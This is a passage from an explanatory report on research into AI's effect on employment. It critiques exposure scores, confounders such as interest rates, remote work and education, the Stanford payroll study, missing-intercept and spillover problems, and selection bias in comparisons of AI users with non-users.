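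Rai found a correlation of 0.86 between AIOE and the GPT-4 score. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job advertisements, reports a correlation of 0.79 between its own AI-generated score and AIOE. That score also correlates at 0.54 with how easily people can do a job from home. If a confounder affects the jobs that all these scores rank highly, each score will produce the same false result.

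For example, suppose AI has had no effect, but employers have cut back on cognitive work for other reasons, so that employment falls by 4% for every standard deviation of cognitive content (roughly, the typical distance of an occupation from the average). A researcher who compares occupations by exposure alone will find a false effect of about 4% multiplied by the exposure score's correlation with cognitive content, provided nothing else connects the score to employment.

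| Score | Correlation with cognitive content | False "AI effect" per standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| AIOE | 0.85 | −3.4% |
| GPT-4 score | 0.70 | −2.8% |
| Patent score | 0.13 | −0.5% |

AIOE and the GPT-4 score agree even though AI did nothing. They would also agree if AI had caused the whole fall, so their agreement can't show whether it did. A score built in a different way provides a harder test. Cohere (2026) reports that scores from different methods and institutions can be weakly or even negatively correlated. But scores may disagree because one of them measures the wrong technology.

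Brynjolfsson and colleagues found better evidence than the agreement between scores. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising where it mainly assists workers. A general slump in cognitive work would not obviously produce that difference. However, they drew the distinction from records of Claude use, which have the biases described above, and the gap between more and less exposed young workers shrinks when they account for education.

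### What to ask of a study that uses one score

When a headline gives a number of exposed workers, a reader should ask which model rated the tasks and how much weight the score gives tasks that need added software. A study that reports the result for only one combination of model and weight leaves out most of the uncertainty.

If the headline is a difference in jobs or pay, how the score ranks occupations matters more than how high the scores are. Readers can check whether the researchers repeated the analysis with a score built from different evidence, and whether the effect kept its size as well as its direction. They can also check whether the gap remains among occupations that involve similar amounts of cognitive work. If the score is based on usage data, it helps to know which company and dates the conversations came from, and whether there is a version weighted to match the workforce.

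Studies that find no effect need the same checks. A poor exposure score puts some affected workers in the comparison group and some unaffected ones in the exposed group, which can make a real loss of jobs look like no change.

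## Did exposed occupations differ in ways other than AI?

Accountants, bank tellers and software developers score high on exposure to AI, and plumbers and dishwashers score low. The two groups also differ in education, in whether people can do the job from home and in how they fared during the pandemic. Any of these differences could be a confounder. The Stanford payroll study is the best place to see how much they matter, because it tests several of them on the same data and reports the results, including those that weaken its headline finding.

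### The Stanford payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, a payroll company whose American clients employ more than 26 million workers. They keep only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and only full-time workers under 70, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million people a month. About 30% of the records lack a job title, and they fill many of these gaps from the same worker's earlier or later records. A second, smaller sample follows firms from January 2018 to show what was happening before the pandemic.

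The team ranks occupations by the 2023 GPT-4 scores and divides them into fifths, which hold very different numbers of workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that in a similar ADP sample, the most exposed fifth of occupations accounts for 38.3% of workers and the least exposed for 6.4%. The team counts workers in six age bands, from 22–25 to 50 and over.

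Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The 19% shortfall comes from comparing these two changes and does not mean that 19% of jobs were lost. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths.

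The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their firms in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed. If employers had been dismissing young staff to replace them with AI, young workers in the most exposed occupations should have become more likely to leave. Base pay barely diverged between the two groups of occupations.

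Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these results are descriptive and do not estimate AI's causal effect. But the age pattern narrows the range of other possible explanations. A collapse in demand for accounting would hurt accountants aged 45 as well as those aged 23. Any other explanation has to account for why the harm was concentrated in exposed occupations and, within them, among the youngest workers.

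### What happens to the gap under each control

To test rival explanations, the researchers calculate how much employment of young workers changed in each occupation and compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed. In the sample that starts in 2018, the gap is 17.9 percentage points. They then control for another characteristic, such as how common remote work is. In effect, they sort occupations into fifths by remote work and measure the exposure gap among occupations in the same fifth. If remote work were the real cause, most of the gap should disappear.

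The table shows the results for workers aged 22 to 25. The 95% confidence intervals follow from the standard errors that the team reports.

| Control | Gap (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work offered in job advertisements | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
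| All three together | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

### Interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, blame the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises for the fall in job advertisements for exposed occupations. Both are economists at Google, which has a commercial interest in the answer, but their case rests on dates and job advertisements that others can check. The Fed began its steepest series of rate rises in forty years in March 2022. Advertisements for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared in November, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

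They also doubt that employers could have replaced people with AI so quickly. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. They say companies could not build OpenAI's technology into their own software until March of that year. The version of ChatGPT with data protection for businesses came out in August.

They explain with simple arithmetic why the young suffered most. If an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65, and employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year, the number aged 22 to 25 falls from 400 to 300, or 25%, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The next age band stays the same size because it loses 100 people at the top and gains 100 from below. A freeze on hiring at every age will therefore look like a freeze aimed at the young.

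Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation with published estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rate changes. The gap moved from 17.9 points to 17.8. On this measure, the more exposed occupations are less sensitive to interest rates, because less exposed trades such as construction depend heavily on borrowing. If that is right, rising rates held back the comparison group and made the gap smaller than it would have been.

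However, the measure comes from rate changes before 2020, mainly captures effects on industries that produce goods, and doesn't separate young workers from older ones. Controlling for a poor measure of a confounder barely changes the estimate, even if the confounder is real, so the small change from 17.9 to 17.8 is weaker evidence than it looks.

The team's answer to the hiring-freeze argument is more convincing. The same gap appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that rarely require a degree. Exposed and less exposed occupations in these groups rely on new recruits to a more similar extent, so a general freeze should have produced a smaller gap. However, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, report that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 once they remove shocks that hit a whole firm in a given month. They accept that the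 earlier losses probably had other causes, at least in part.

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank and colleagues test the role of interest rates in a different way, using claims for unemployment insurance. They find a large rise in unemployment risk for exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but it is no longer statistically significant once they allow exposed occupations to respond to the Fed's policy rate. However, there is only one national policy rate, which was close to zero during the pandemic, rose in 2022 and stayed well above zero while AI spread. Anything else that hurt exposed occupations with the same timing, including AI, could be mistaken for an effect of interest rates.

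The other study, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), is a Census Bureau working paper by L. C. Tucker. Tucker estimates that monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment by mid-2025, but finds no evidence that it explains the sudden drop in hiring. The gap in the Stanford data also kept widening into 2026, after interest rates had stabilised and then come down. Rates probably contributed to the early losses, but they don't explain the later ones well.

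### The technology slump

Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A change in American tax law that took effect in 2022 also required companies to spread deductions for software development over five years instead of taking them at once. Frank and colleagues list both as possible reasons why exposed occupations were in trouble early.

This rival explanation is the easiest to test because researchers can leave out the technology industry. In the sample that starts in 2021, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations is 19.3 points. It falls to 19.0 points without computer occupations and to 16.6 points without technology firms, so most of the gap comes from other occupations and firms. The most exposed fifth also includes receptionists, bookkeepers and customer service representatives, many of whom work outside the technology industry. The test does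 not rule out a similar hiring boom and bust in other industries.

### Remote work

Beginners learn from the people around them and are harder to supervise remotely. If remote work makes them more expensive to train, employers will prefer experienced staff. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that this explains much of the decline in junior hiring that others attribute to AI. They use 243 million records of new hires from online résumés and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Fortune (2026) reports that the share of new hires going to junior workers in the study's data has fallen to 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries.

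Occupations that rank higher on AI exposure also tend to rank higher on remote work, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. When Lambert and Schindler test either measure alone, it seems to explain the decline in the junior share of new hires. By 2025, that share had fallen by around 5 points more in occupations two standard deviations higher on the measure. When they include both measures, the link with remote work remains, while the link with AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

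Lambert and Schindler also find that firms and regions that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 went on to hire relatively fewer juniors than others with a similar mix of occupations. Their results cover only the hiring of junior workers relative to senior ones, up to 2025, and they do not conclude that AI has had no effect on the labour market.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis on the ADP records, following the original method as closely as they could, and got the opposite result. The table shows how much the junior share of new hires changed between 2019 and 2025 for each standard deviation of exposure.

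| | Each measure alone | Both measures together |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | −1.06 points | −1.52 points |
| Remote work | −0.32 points | +0.59 points |

The difference may come from the data or from the definition of a junior worker. Lambert and Schindler classify hires by the position and the person's work history, while the Stanford team classifies them by age. A 40-year-old who changes careers and takes an entry-level job could count as junior in one study but not in the other.

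Two measures that overlap this much are also hard to separate. The result depends on the few occupations that score high on one and low on the other, such as bank tellers, who are highly exposed to AI but cannot easily work from home. If tellers are losing their jobs because banks are closing branches, AI's estimated effect on jobs will look worse and remote work's will look better. In the Stanford replication with both measures included, the AI estimate for 2018 is 0.59 points below its 2019 level, so it can move by more than half a point in a year for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT or the pandemic.

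A simpler check is to look only at jobs that people cannot do from home. Among these, young people's employment still grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations. Controlling for remote work in the main employment comparison reduces the gap from 17.9 points to 15.2. Remote work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap in the ADP data. Its role in junior hiring more widely is unsettled, because two large datasets give conflicting results and nobody has shown why.

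Remote work and AI may also be linked. The economist David Deming argues, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, that the pandemic broke up junior jobs and put routine office tasks into a form a machine could read. If he is right, some of the damage that looks like an effect of remote work is also an effect of AI, and a study that subtracts the effect of remote work will also remove part of the effect of AI.

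### Education

Education is the only control that changes the Stanford result much. When the team compares occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap falls from 17.9 points to 9.1. With controls for interest rates and remote work added, it is 8.0 points and no longer statistically significant. In the sample that starts in 2021, the drop is larger, from 19.3 points to 5.9 with education alone.

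The interval around the 8.0-point estimate runs from a 19-point loss to a 3-point gain, so the data are compatible with no gap and with one as big as the original. The interval is wide because education and exposure are strongly correlated. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has a workforce that is more than 35% graduates. Occupations in which most workers have degrees therefore have no counterpart in that fifth, and the estimate relies on less direct comparisons.

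The halving is harder to interpret. Education may be a confounder. Pupils and students lost a lot of teaching during the pandemic, and employers may have become less keen on recent graduates for that reason or for others unrelated to AI. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so they would have suffered more, and the simple comparison would overstate AI's effect.

But AI may itself reduce demand for graduates. Language models are good at what people learn from textbooks and lectures, so employers may now need fewer people with that kind of knowledge. If so, controlling for education would hide part of AI's effect, just as controlling for cognitive content can.

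The same figures can fit both explanations. In the invented example below, all occupations are the same size, and graduates dominate three-quarters of the more exposed ones but only a quarter of the less exposed ones.

| Change in young people's employment | Mostly graduates | Few graduates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | −24% | −8% | −20% |
| Less exposed occupations | −16% | 0% | −4% |

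The simple comparison gives a gap of 16 percentage points (−20% versus −4%). Among occupations with similar education, the gap is 8 points (−24% versus −16%, and −8% versus 0%).

Suppose employers lost interest in graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, and this cut employment by 16 points in every graduate occupation. Suppose also that AI cut employment by another 8 points in every exposed occupation. The simple comparison would put AI's effect at 16 points, twice its true size.

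Now suppose AI caused every loss in the table. It reduced demand for graduates everywhere, even in occupations with low exposure scores, because the scores don't capture everything AI can do. The share of graduates is then a second measure of exposure. AI has cut employment by 20% in one group and 4% in the other, so the true difference is 16 points, and controlling for education removes half of it from the estimate. The table is identical in both cases, so we can't tell from it which one is true.

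Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the control as two ends of a range. That is sensible, but the true effect could lie outside it. The share of graduates in an occupation doesn't measure what they studied or when. If employers became less willing to hire recent business graduates in particular, the control would account for only part of that change, and the remaining 9.1 points would still be too high an estimate of AI's effect.

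In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed, and this split is visible for workers up to age 30. A slump in the graduate job market can't easily explain that. In occupations where more than 70% have a degree, young people's employment fell overall and exposure made much less difference. This fits a general slump in graduate hiring, but it would also fit an AI effect that reached nearly all graduate jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees. The institute takes this as a sign that AI is probably not responsible. The rise also counts against the idea that only graduates are affected.

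Frank and colleagues used millions of course syllabuses to estimate how much of each graduate's coursework covered tasks that language models can help with. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this coursework found their first jobs faster and earned more, though the differences were at most a few hundredths of a standard deviation. This is some evidence against the view that AI has devalued what colleges teach, but more employable students may have chosen these courses.

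When an estimated effect disappears after researchers control for another factor, AI may still have had an effect if it could have worked by changing that factor. If AI could not have changed the factor, and the control measures it well, the original estimate was probably misleading.

### What was happening before ChatGPT

Controls only deal with confounders that somebody has thought of and measured. A pre-trend can expose the others.

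Frank and colleagues used monthly unemployment insurance records from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in a given occupation and state was claiming benefits. This risk is typically 20–80% lower in exposed occupations. The gap grew in 2020 and 2021, when many desk workers could stay at home, then began shrinking in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch. After the launch, risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off, but it should have kept rising if AI were the cause.

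People looking for their first job often can't claim unemployment benefits, so these records miss many of the young workers at the centre of the Stanford study. To cover them, the team used more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT came out, graduates from the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already entering the most exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. Recent graduates were also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests the problem extended beyond exposed jobs.

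Tucker's evidence is mixed. The Census Bureau data cover industries within each state, not occupations. In the most exposed fifth of these state-industry groups, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, and hiring dropped immediately. Employment remained stable in less exposed industries. But when Tucker also compares young workers with older ones, the results give some evidence that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. The immediate drop in hiring is also hard to attribute to AI, because few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot by early 2023. Some employers may have stopped hiring in anticipation, or something else may have changed that winter.

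The Stanford team finds and measures a pre-trend in its data. The table shows young people's employment in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, with the average for 2018 and 2019 set to zero.

| Date | Relative position |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 0 |
| Mid-2020 | +13 points |
| November 2022 | about 0 |
| June 2026 | −17 points |

Exposed occupations gained 13 points during the pandemic and have since lost 30. A study that started in mid-2020 would report the full 30-point fall, although the first 13 points only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 took exposed occupations below their old position. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the end of a boom can't explain those 17 points, because the decline should have stopped once things were back to normal in late 2022, but it continued for more than three years.

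That is a good argument, but the pace of the decline gives less support to the AI explanation. The relative position fell by 13 points in the roughly 29 months before November 2022, about 0.45 points a month, and by 17 points in the next 43 months, about 0.40 points a month. At the earlier rate, it would have fallen by about 19 points (43 × 0.45) in the later period, slightly more than it did.

The answer depends on what caused the first 13 points. If the cause was only the end of the pandemic boom, something else must have continued the decline from about the time ChatGPT appeared. If it was a longer-lasting change, such as the spread of remote work, that change could have kept pushing exposed occupations down even without AI.

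### How much of the result survives

Some of the Stanford evidence links the declines to AI more directly than the headline gap does. Declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, and this link weakens steadily with workers' age. For the youngest workers, employment falls by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in such use. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations also fell most, by about 19%, in the states with the most Claude use relative to the size of the workforce. Those states may differ from others in many ways, so the state comparison is only suggestive.

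The team also compares occupations within the same firm, which controls for anything that affected all of a firm's young workers equally, such as a general hiring freeze. Employment of young workers is about 7% lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and 11% lower in the second most exposed fifth. Both declines are much smaller than the headline figure, but in the same direction.

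These checks still show that young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind at firms that use ADP, where the gap is wider than in national surveys. The technology slump does not explain the gap, and interest rates are unlikely to explain the decline since 2024. But the evidence does not support the claim that AI caused a 19% shortfall, because differences linked to education could account for half of the gap or more, the evidence on remote work conflicts, and exposed occupations were losing ground for about two years before ChatGPT. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, especially where it automates tasks, but the comparison cannot show by how much.

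## Does a gap between groups mean that jobs were lost?

Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap in the Stanford payroll study, we wouldn't know how many jobs young people had lost to it, because the figure compares two groups of occupations and AI may have affected employment in both.

### One dataset, five headlines

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% from its November 2022 level in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall in the more exposed occupations, relative to the others, is therefore about 19% (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

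At the start, about 570 of every 1,000 young workers had jobs in the exposed occupations and 430 had jobs in less exposed ones. By June 2026, the exposed occupations employed about 507 and the less exposed ones 473, for a total of 980. Employment in the whole age group therefore fell by only about 2%.

An editor could take any of these headlines from the same payroll records:

| Figure | What it compares | Possible headline |
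|---|---|---|
| −11% | Exposed occupations in 2022 and 2026 | Young people's jobs in AI-exposed work fall by a tenth |
| −19% | Exposed occupations with where 10% growth would have put them | Young workers in exposed jobs fall 19% behind |
| 21 points | The two growth rates | Growth gap between young workers passes 20 points |
| −2% | All workers aged 22 to 25 | Employment of people in their early twenties barely moves |
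| +6% | Workers of all ages | Employment keeps growing despite AI |

The Stanford team's own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), reports both the stable total and the widening gap, and includes both findings in its title. A newspaper that reported only one would mislead its readers.

### The missing intercept

Each row below starts with an economy of 1,000 exposed jobs and 1,000 unexposed ones, where neither number would have changed without AI. In every row, employment in exposed occupations ends up 20 percentage points behind employment in unexposed ones.

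| What AI does | Exposed jobs | Unexposed jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys 200 exposed jobs | 800 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Moves 100 workers from exposed to unexposed jobs | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Creates 200 unexposed jobs | 1,000 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| Destroys 300 exposed and 100 unexposed jobs | 700 | 900 | 1,600 |

In the second row, the comparison counts each worker's move twice, once as a loss in the exposed group and once as a gain in the other. Meng and Chen (2026) warn in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that such moves can enlarge the measured decline. The result in the third row could occur if cheaper office work let companies open more shops and hire more shop staff. The result in the fourth could occur if office workers who lost their jobs stopped eating out and restaurants cut staff too.

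In each row, AI's effect on a group's employment can be written as

effect = a + b × exposed,

where "exposed" is 1 for the exposed group and 0 for the other. The comparison gives b, which is −20 points every time. The effect that both groups share is a, and it is 0, +10, +20 and −10 points in the four rows. Economists call a the missing intercept. Researchers can see how much employment changed in the unexposed group, but not how much of that change was due to AI.

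The same uncertainty applies to the Stanford figures. The next table shows the change in jobs for every 1,000 young workers employed in November 2022, assuming that AI explains the whole gap and that both groups would have grown at the same rate without it.

| Growth without AI | Effect on exposed jobs | Effect on less exposed jobs | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −63 | +43 | −20 |
| 6% | −97 | +17 | −80 |
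| 10% | −120 | 0 | −120 |
| 15% | −148 | −22 | −170 |

The 19% figure uses the third row, which assumes that AI has no effect on the less exposed occupations. The second row uses the growth rate for workers of all ages. The total loss is more than eight times as large in the last row as in the first, although both rows use the same payroll records.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some evidence against the first row. If many displaced young people had moved into less exposed occupations, employment of young people there should have grown unusually fast. It grew by about 10%, while growth for the different age groups in those occupations ranged from 5% to 16%, with no clear pattern. Young workers' rate of switching between more and less exposed occupations also changed little. But switching rates don't count a graduate who would have become a programmer and instead starts work in a shop,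 because she never held the exposed job.

### Firms that grow at their rivals' expense

Comparisons between firms have the same problem. If a firm with 100 employees adopts AI and hires 10 people from a rival that also has 100, the adopter's employment growth is 20 percentage points higher than the rival's, but the two firms still employ 200 people in total.

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturing firms from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought industrial robots, but these firms were large and accounted for 20% of employment. Their hours worked grew by 10.9% more than at similar firms without robots. This gap alone does not show that robots created jobs overall.

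The team then looked at what happened to competitors by comparing firms in the same main industry that sold different shares of their products in markets where rivals had bought robots. A firm's employment fell by 2.5% for every 10-percentage-point increase in robot adoption by its competitors.

To estimate the total for the industry, Acemoglu and colleagues gave larger firms more weight and accounted for competitors' robots. The adopters' own gain shrank to about 3.5%, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Since adopters made up 20% of employment, that gain added 0.7% to the industry total (0.20 × 3.5%). Losses from competition subtracted 3.9%, so industry employment fell by 3.2%. These are associations, and firms that lost ground to robot users may have had other problems. The calculation also leaves out any jobs that cheaper manufactured goods created in other industries, so it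 still misses part of the effect on total employment.

Spillovers can also distort a study that finds losses at adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used résumés covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms and found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI relative to firms that did not. This comparison overstates the total loss if the juniors whom adopters turned away found work at the other firms, and understates it if the other firms also cut junior jobs because they were losing customers to adopters.

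Jobs can also move to firms that a study doesn't observe. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this as a particular concern with their payroll data, which include few firms with under ten employees. Some of the missing entry-level jobs may now be at small new businesses.

### Stable totals can hide losses

AI could still have harmed some workers even if total employment is stable. In the Stanford data, employment across all ages grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, so even a large loss among them barely affects the total. If they were 9% of all workers and AI had eliminated 120 of every 1,000 of their jobs, total employment would be only about 1% lower (0.09 × 12%), which a normal year's growth could hide.

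Dallas Fed economists Atkinson and Yamco (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a national household survey. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, they found that employment declines were associated with AI exposure only among younger workers, which suggests only a slight effect on overall unemployment so far.

The 11 exposed occupations in the Danish adoption study accounted for a steady 20% of the country's working hours and earnings after chatbots arrived. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell in several of them, including software development and customer support.

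### Can two null results rule out spillovers?

Humlum and Vestergaard address the missing intercept. They found no effect on chatbot users' pay or hours, and no effect on employment at workplaces that encourage chatbots compared with those that don't. They argue that these results together imply small spillovers. An adopting workplace affects its rivals by changing its own behaviour, for example by hiring their staff or undercutting their prices, so if adopters haven't changed relative to their rivals, the rivals have had little to react to.

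The researchers also looked for spillovers at other levels. Non-users at workplaces that encourage chatbots fared about as well as non-users elsewhere, so there is little sign that users affected their colleagues. The steady 20% share suggests that the exposed occupations as a whole did not fall behind the rest of the economy. But this comparison between groups would miss an effect that was the same across all occupations.

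To put a number on the spillovers, Humlum and Vestergaard use a model of how firms compete for customers and workers. If chatbots have no effect on users' pay, their formula reduces to

change in pay at other workplaces = s × n ÷ e,

where s is the share of workplaces that encourage chatbots, n is the extra employment growth at those workplaces, and e measures how readily customers switch firms when prices differ. About 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots, and the data rule out employment effects above 2%. If e is 3, a value chosen here for illustration, the largest possible spillover is 0.43 × 2% ÷ 3, or about 0.3% of pay.

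That is reassuring about pay, but it cannot show whether jobs were lost. The model keeps the total number of workers fixed, so anyone who leaves one workplace moves to another, and total employment in the model cannot fall.

The model also assumes that employers raise users' pay for any increase in productivity, so if pay hasn't changed, productivity hasn't either. But many Danish users reported that chatbots saved them time even though their pay had not changed. If those savings are real and employers keep the gains, adopters could cut prices and take customers from rivals without changing pay. The workplace comparison could help detect this, since rivals that lost customers would probably shrink relative to adopters.

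The weakest assumption is that AI affects hiring only after a firm adopts it. Suppose 100 workplaces encourage chatbots and 100 do not, and each normally hires ten graduates a year. Managers at all 200 expect AI to do more of the work soon, so each workplace hires only eight. The comparison shows no effect, although the workplaces hired 400 fewer graduates than usual. Similarly, if customers used chatbots to write their own advertisements, marketing agencies would lose work whether or not they had adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that anticipation would bias their estimates towards zero, and name hiring freezes of this kind as a possible reason for the fall in early-career jobs.

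Humlum and Vestergaard's own figures are consistent with chatbot adoption causing some of the decline in young workers' share of jobs. In the exposed occupations, the share of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%. The data rule out a relative fall of more than a third of a point at workplaces that encourage chatbots. Those workplaces make up 43% of the total, so adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of the decline (0.43 × 0.33). Humlum and Vestergaard call this a small fraction, but it is nearly a quarter of the decline. Hiring cuts in anticipation of AI could account for some of the rest.

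They also asked workers directly, and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. But everyone invited already had a job in one of the 11 occupations, so the survey could not reach people employers had decided not to hire.

In other equilibrium models, workers can change occupations. In *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change* (Carpena and Galle, 2026), the outcome depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines, how much more customers buy when prices fall, and how readily workers move. Demand for workers in the affected occupation rises if customers respond more strongly than firms replace workers, and falls otherwise. When workers can move more easily, the effect on pay spreads across more occupations. Koca points out, using another model, that this reduces the loss for people whom AI replaces, but workers whose jobs AI cannot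 do face more competition. A small pay gap between exposed and unexposed occupations could therefore mean that pay has fallen in both.

### Where did the workers go?

Researchers can avoid some of these assumptions by following people instead of jobs. Household surveys include young people who are looking for work, while payroll records do not. The surveys also show whether people who would once have entered an exposed occupation are now in another job, unemployed or studying.

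According to Courier Texas's summary of the Dallas Fed study, fewer young people are entering exposed occupations, and layoffs do not seem to be causing the decline. Studies that follow only workers who lost exposed jobs would therefore miss most of the people affected.

According to the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, the share of Americans aged 18 to 24 with a job fell by more than 2 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025. The decline came mainly from higher unemployment, not from young people giving up the search for work. It is therefore unlikely that all the young people who missed out on exposed jobs found other work.

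A gap between groups does not show how many people missed out on jobs because of AI. The St. Louis Fed attributes most of the decline to weaker demand for labour across the economy, and finds no comparable decline among people aged 25 to 64 once it accounts for that weakness. But if AI has reduced hiring in every occupation, that reduction is part of the weaker demand.

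## Are AI users being compared with people like them?

Comparing AI users with non-users avoids relying on exposure scores, but the reasons people and firms take up AI often affect pay and hiring too. Economists call this selection, a difference between groups that arises because people or firms chose, or were chosen, to be in them.

### Computers and pencils

Economists had the same argument about computers. In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1993), Krueger estimated that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10% to 15% more than similar workers who did not. He used large household surveys from 1984 and 1989. Between those years, the share of workers using computers rose from about 25% to 37%. In his 1991 working paper, an earlier version of the study, the gap in hourly pay shrank as he compared more similar workers.

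| Workers compared, 1989 | Pay gap |
|---|---|
| All users and all non-users | 38.4% |
| Similar education, experience and other personal traits | 20.6% |
| Also in the same broad occupational group | 17.6% |
| In the same narrower occupational group instead | 13.9% |
| Also in the same industry | 11.4% |

The steady decline suggests the gap might have shrunk further if the surveys had measured more about each worker. Krueger recognized this problem and reasoned that if employers had given computers to their best workers first, the gap should have narrowed as computers reached everyone else. It had grown slightly instead, so he tentatively concluded that using a computer raised pay.

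DiNardo and Pischke (1996), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, tried the same method on three German surveys, each with nearly 30,000 workers. These surveys also asked about other tools. The table shows the pay gaps between users and non-users with similar education, experience and other traits. (The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages at this size.)

| Tool or working condition | Pay gap |
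|---|---|
| Computer | +11 to +17 |
| Telephone | +12 to +14 |
| Pen or pencil | +11 to +13 |
| Calculator | +9 to +13 |
| Sitting down | about +10 |
| Hammer, screwdriver or other hand tool | about −10 |

The 12% pay gap for pencil users must come mostly from differences between workers or jobs, because using a pencil can't plausibly raise pay that much. People who write at work tend to have office jobs and the skills that go with them, and the surveys captured those skills poorly. Computer users tend to have office jobs too, so their pay gap could come from the same differences, and the method can't show whether it does. Comparing people within narrow occupations did not solve the problem, because users of office tools still earned 4% to 7% more.

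DiNardo and Pischke also answered Krueger's argument about timing. Specialists used the early mainframes, and many managers got a computer only when PCs arrived, so computers did not spread steadily from the best-paid workers down. In Germany, use grew much faster among the more educated.

This shows that Krueger's comparison would have produced a premium even if computers had no effect on pay, but it doesn't prove that they had none. Following the same people over time is a better test, and early studies that did this had mixed results. In a French study that DiNardo and Pischke describe, computer users earned 7% more than non-users, but workers who started using a computer gained less than 1%. In a British study, about two-thirds of the gap remained, although its author had to assume that nobody in the sample used a computer at the start. A later paper, *Computers and the Wage Structure*,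 used other data and also concluded that the measured premium was too high.

### Chatbot users in Denmark

For the Danish adoption study, Humlum and Vestergaard had the records to run both kinds of test on chatbots. They picked 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, journalists, office clerks and teachers, and invited 115,000 workers to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024. About 25,000 answered each time, and those in the second round worked at 7,000 workplaces. The national statistics office linked their answers to the tax authorities' monthly records of pay, hours and occupation, which run to December 2024.

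The researchers compared chatbot users with non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbots. Among workers of similar age, sex, experience and occupation, users earned about 9% more if their employer encouraged chatbots and about 4% more if their employer did not. Pay records show that both gaps existed before ChatGPT came out, and neither widened afterwards in a way that chatbots could explain. A researcher with only the 2024 survey could have reported the 9% gap as a wage premium for using AI.

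Users' pay was already growing slightly faster than non-users' before chatbots. The estimate that rules out average effects above 2% is adjusted for this trend, on the assumption that it would have continued. If the trend would have faded without chatbots, the adjustment could hide a small gain. Without the adjustment, the monthly estimates still rule out changes above 3%.

The researchers found no detectable effect on the pay of people who used chatbots every day, or of those who said they saved more than an hour a day. They also found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, though the estimates for single occupations are imprecise. The result held when they used only the differences in use that came from employers' policies, which is a useful check because those policies depend less on how ambitious each employee is.

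One outcome in the official records did change. By December 2024, chatbot users had increased their hours in their current occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, because more of them had recently switched into it. The link was strongest among IT support workers, followed by office clerks, and absent among teachers and accountants, who need years of formal training.

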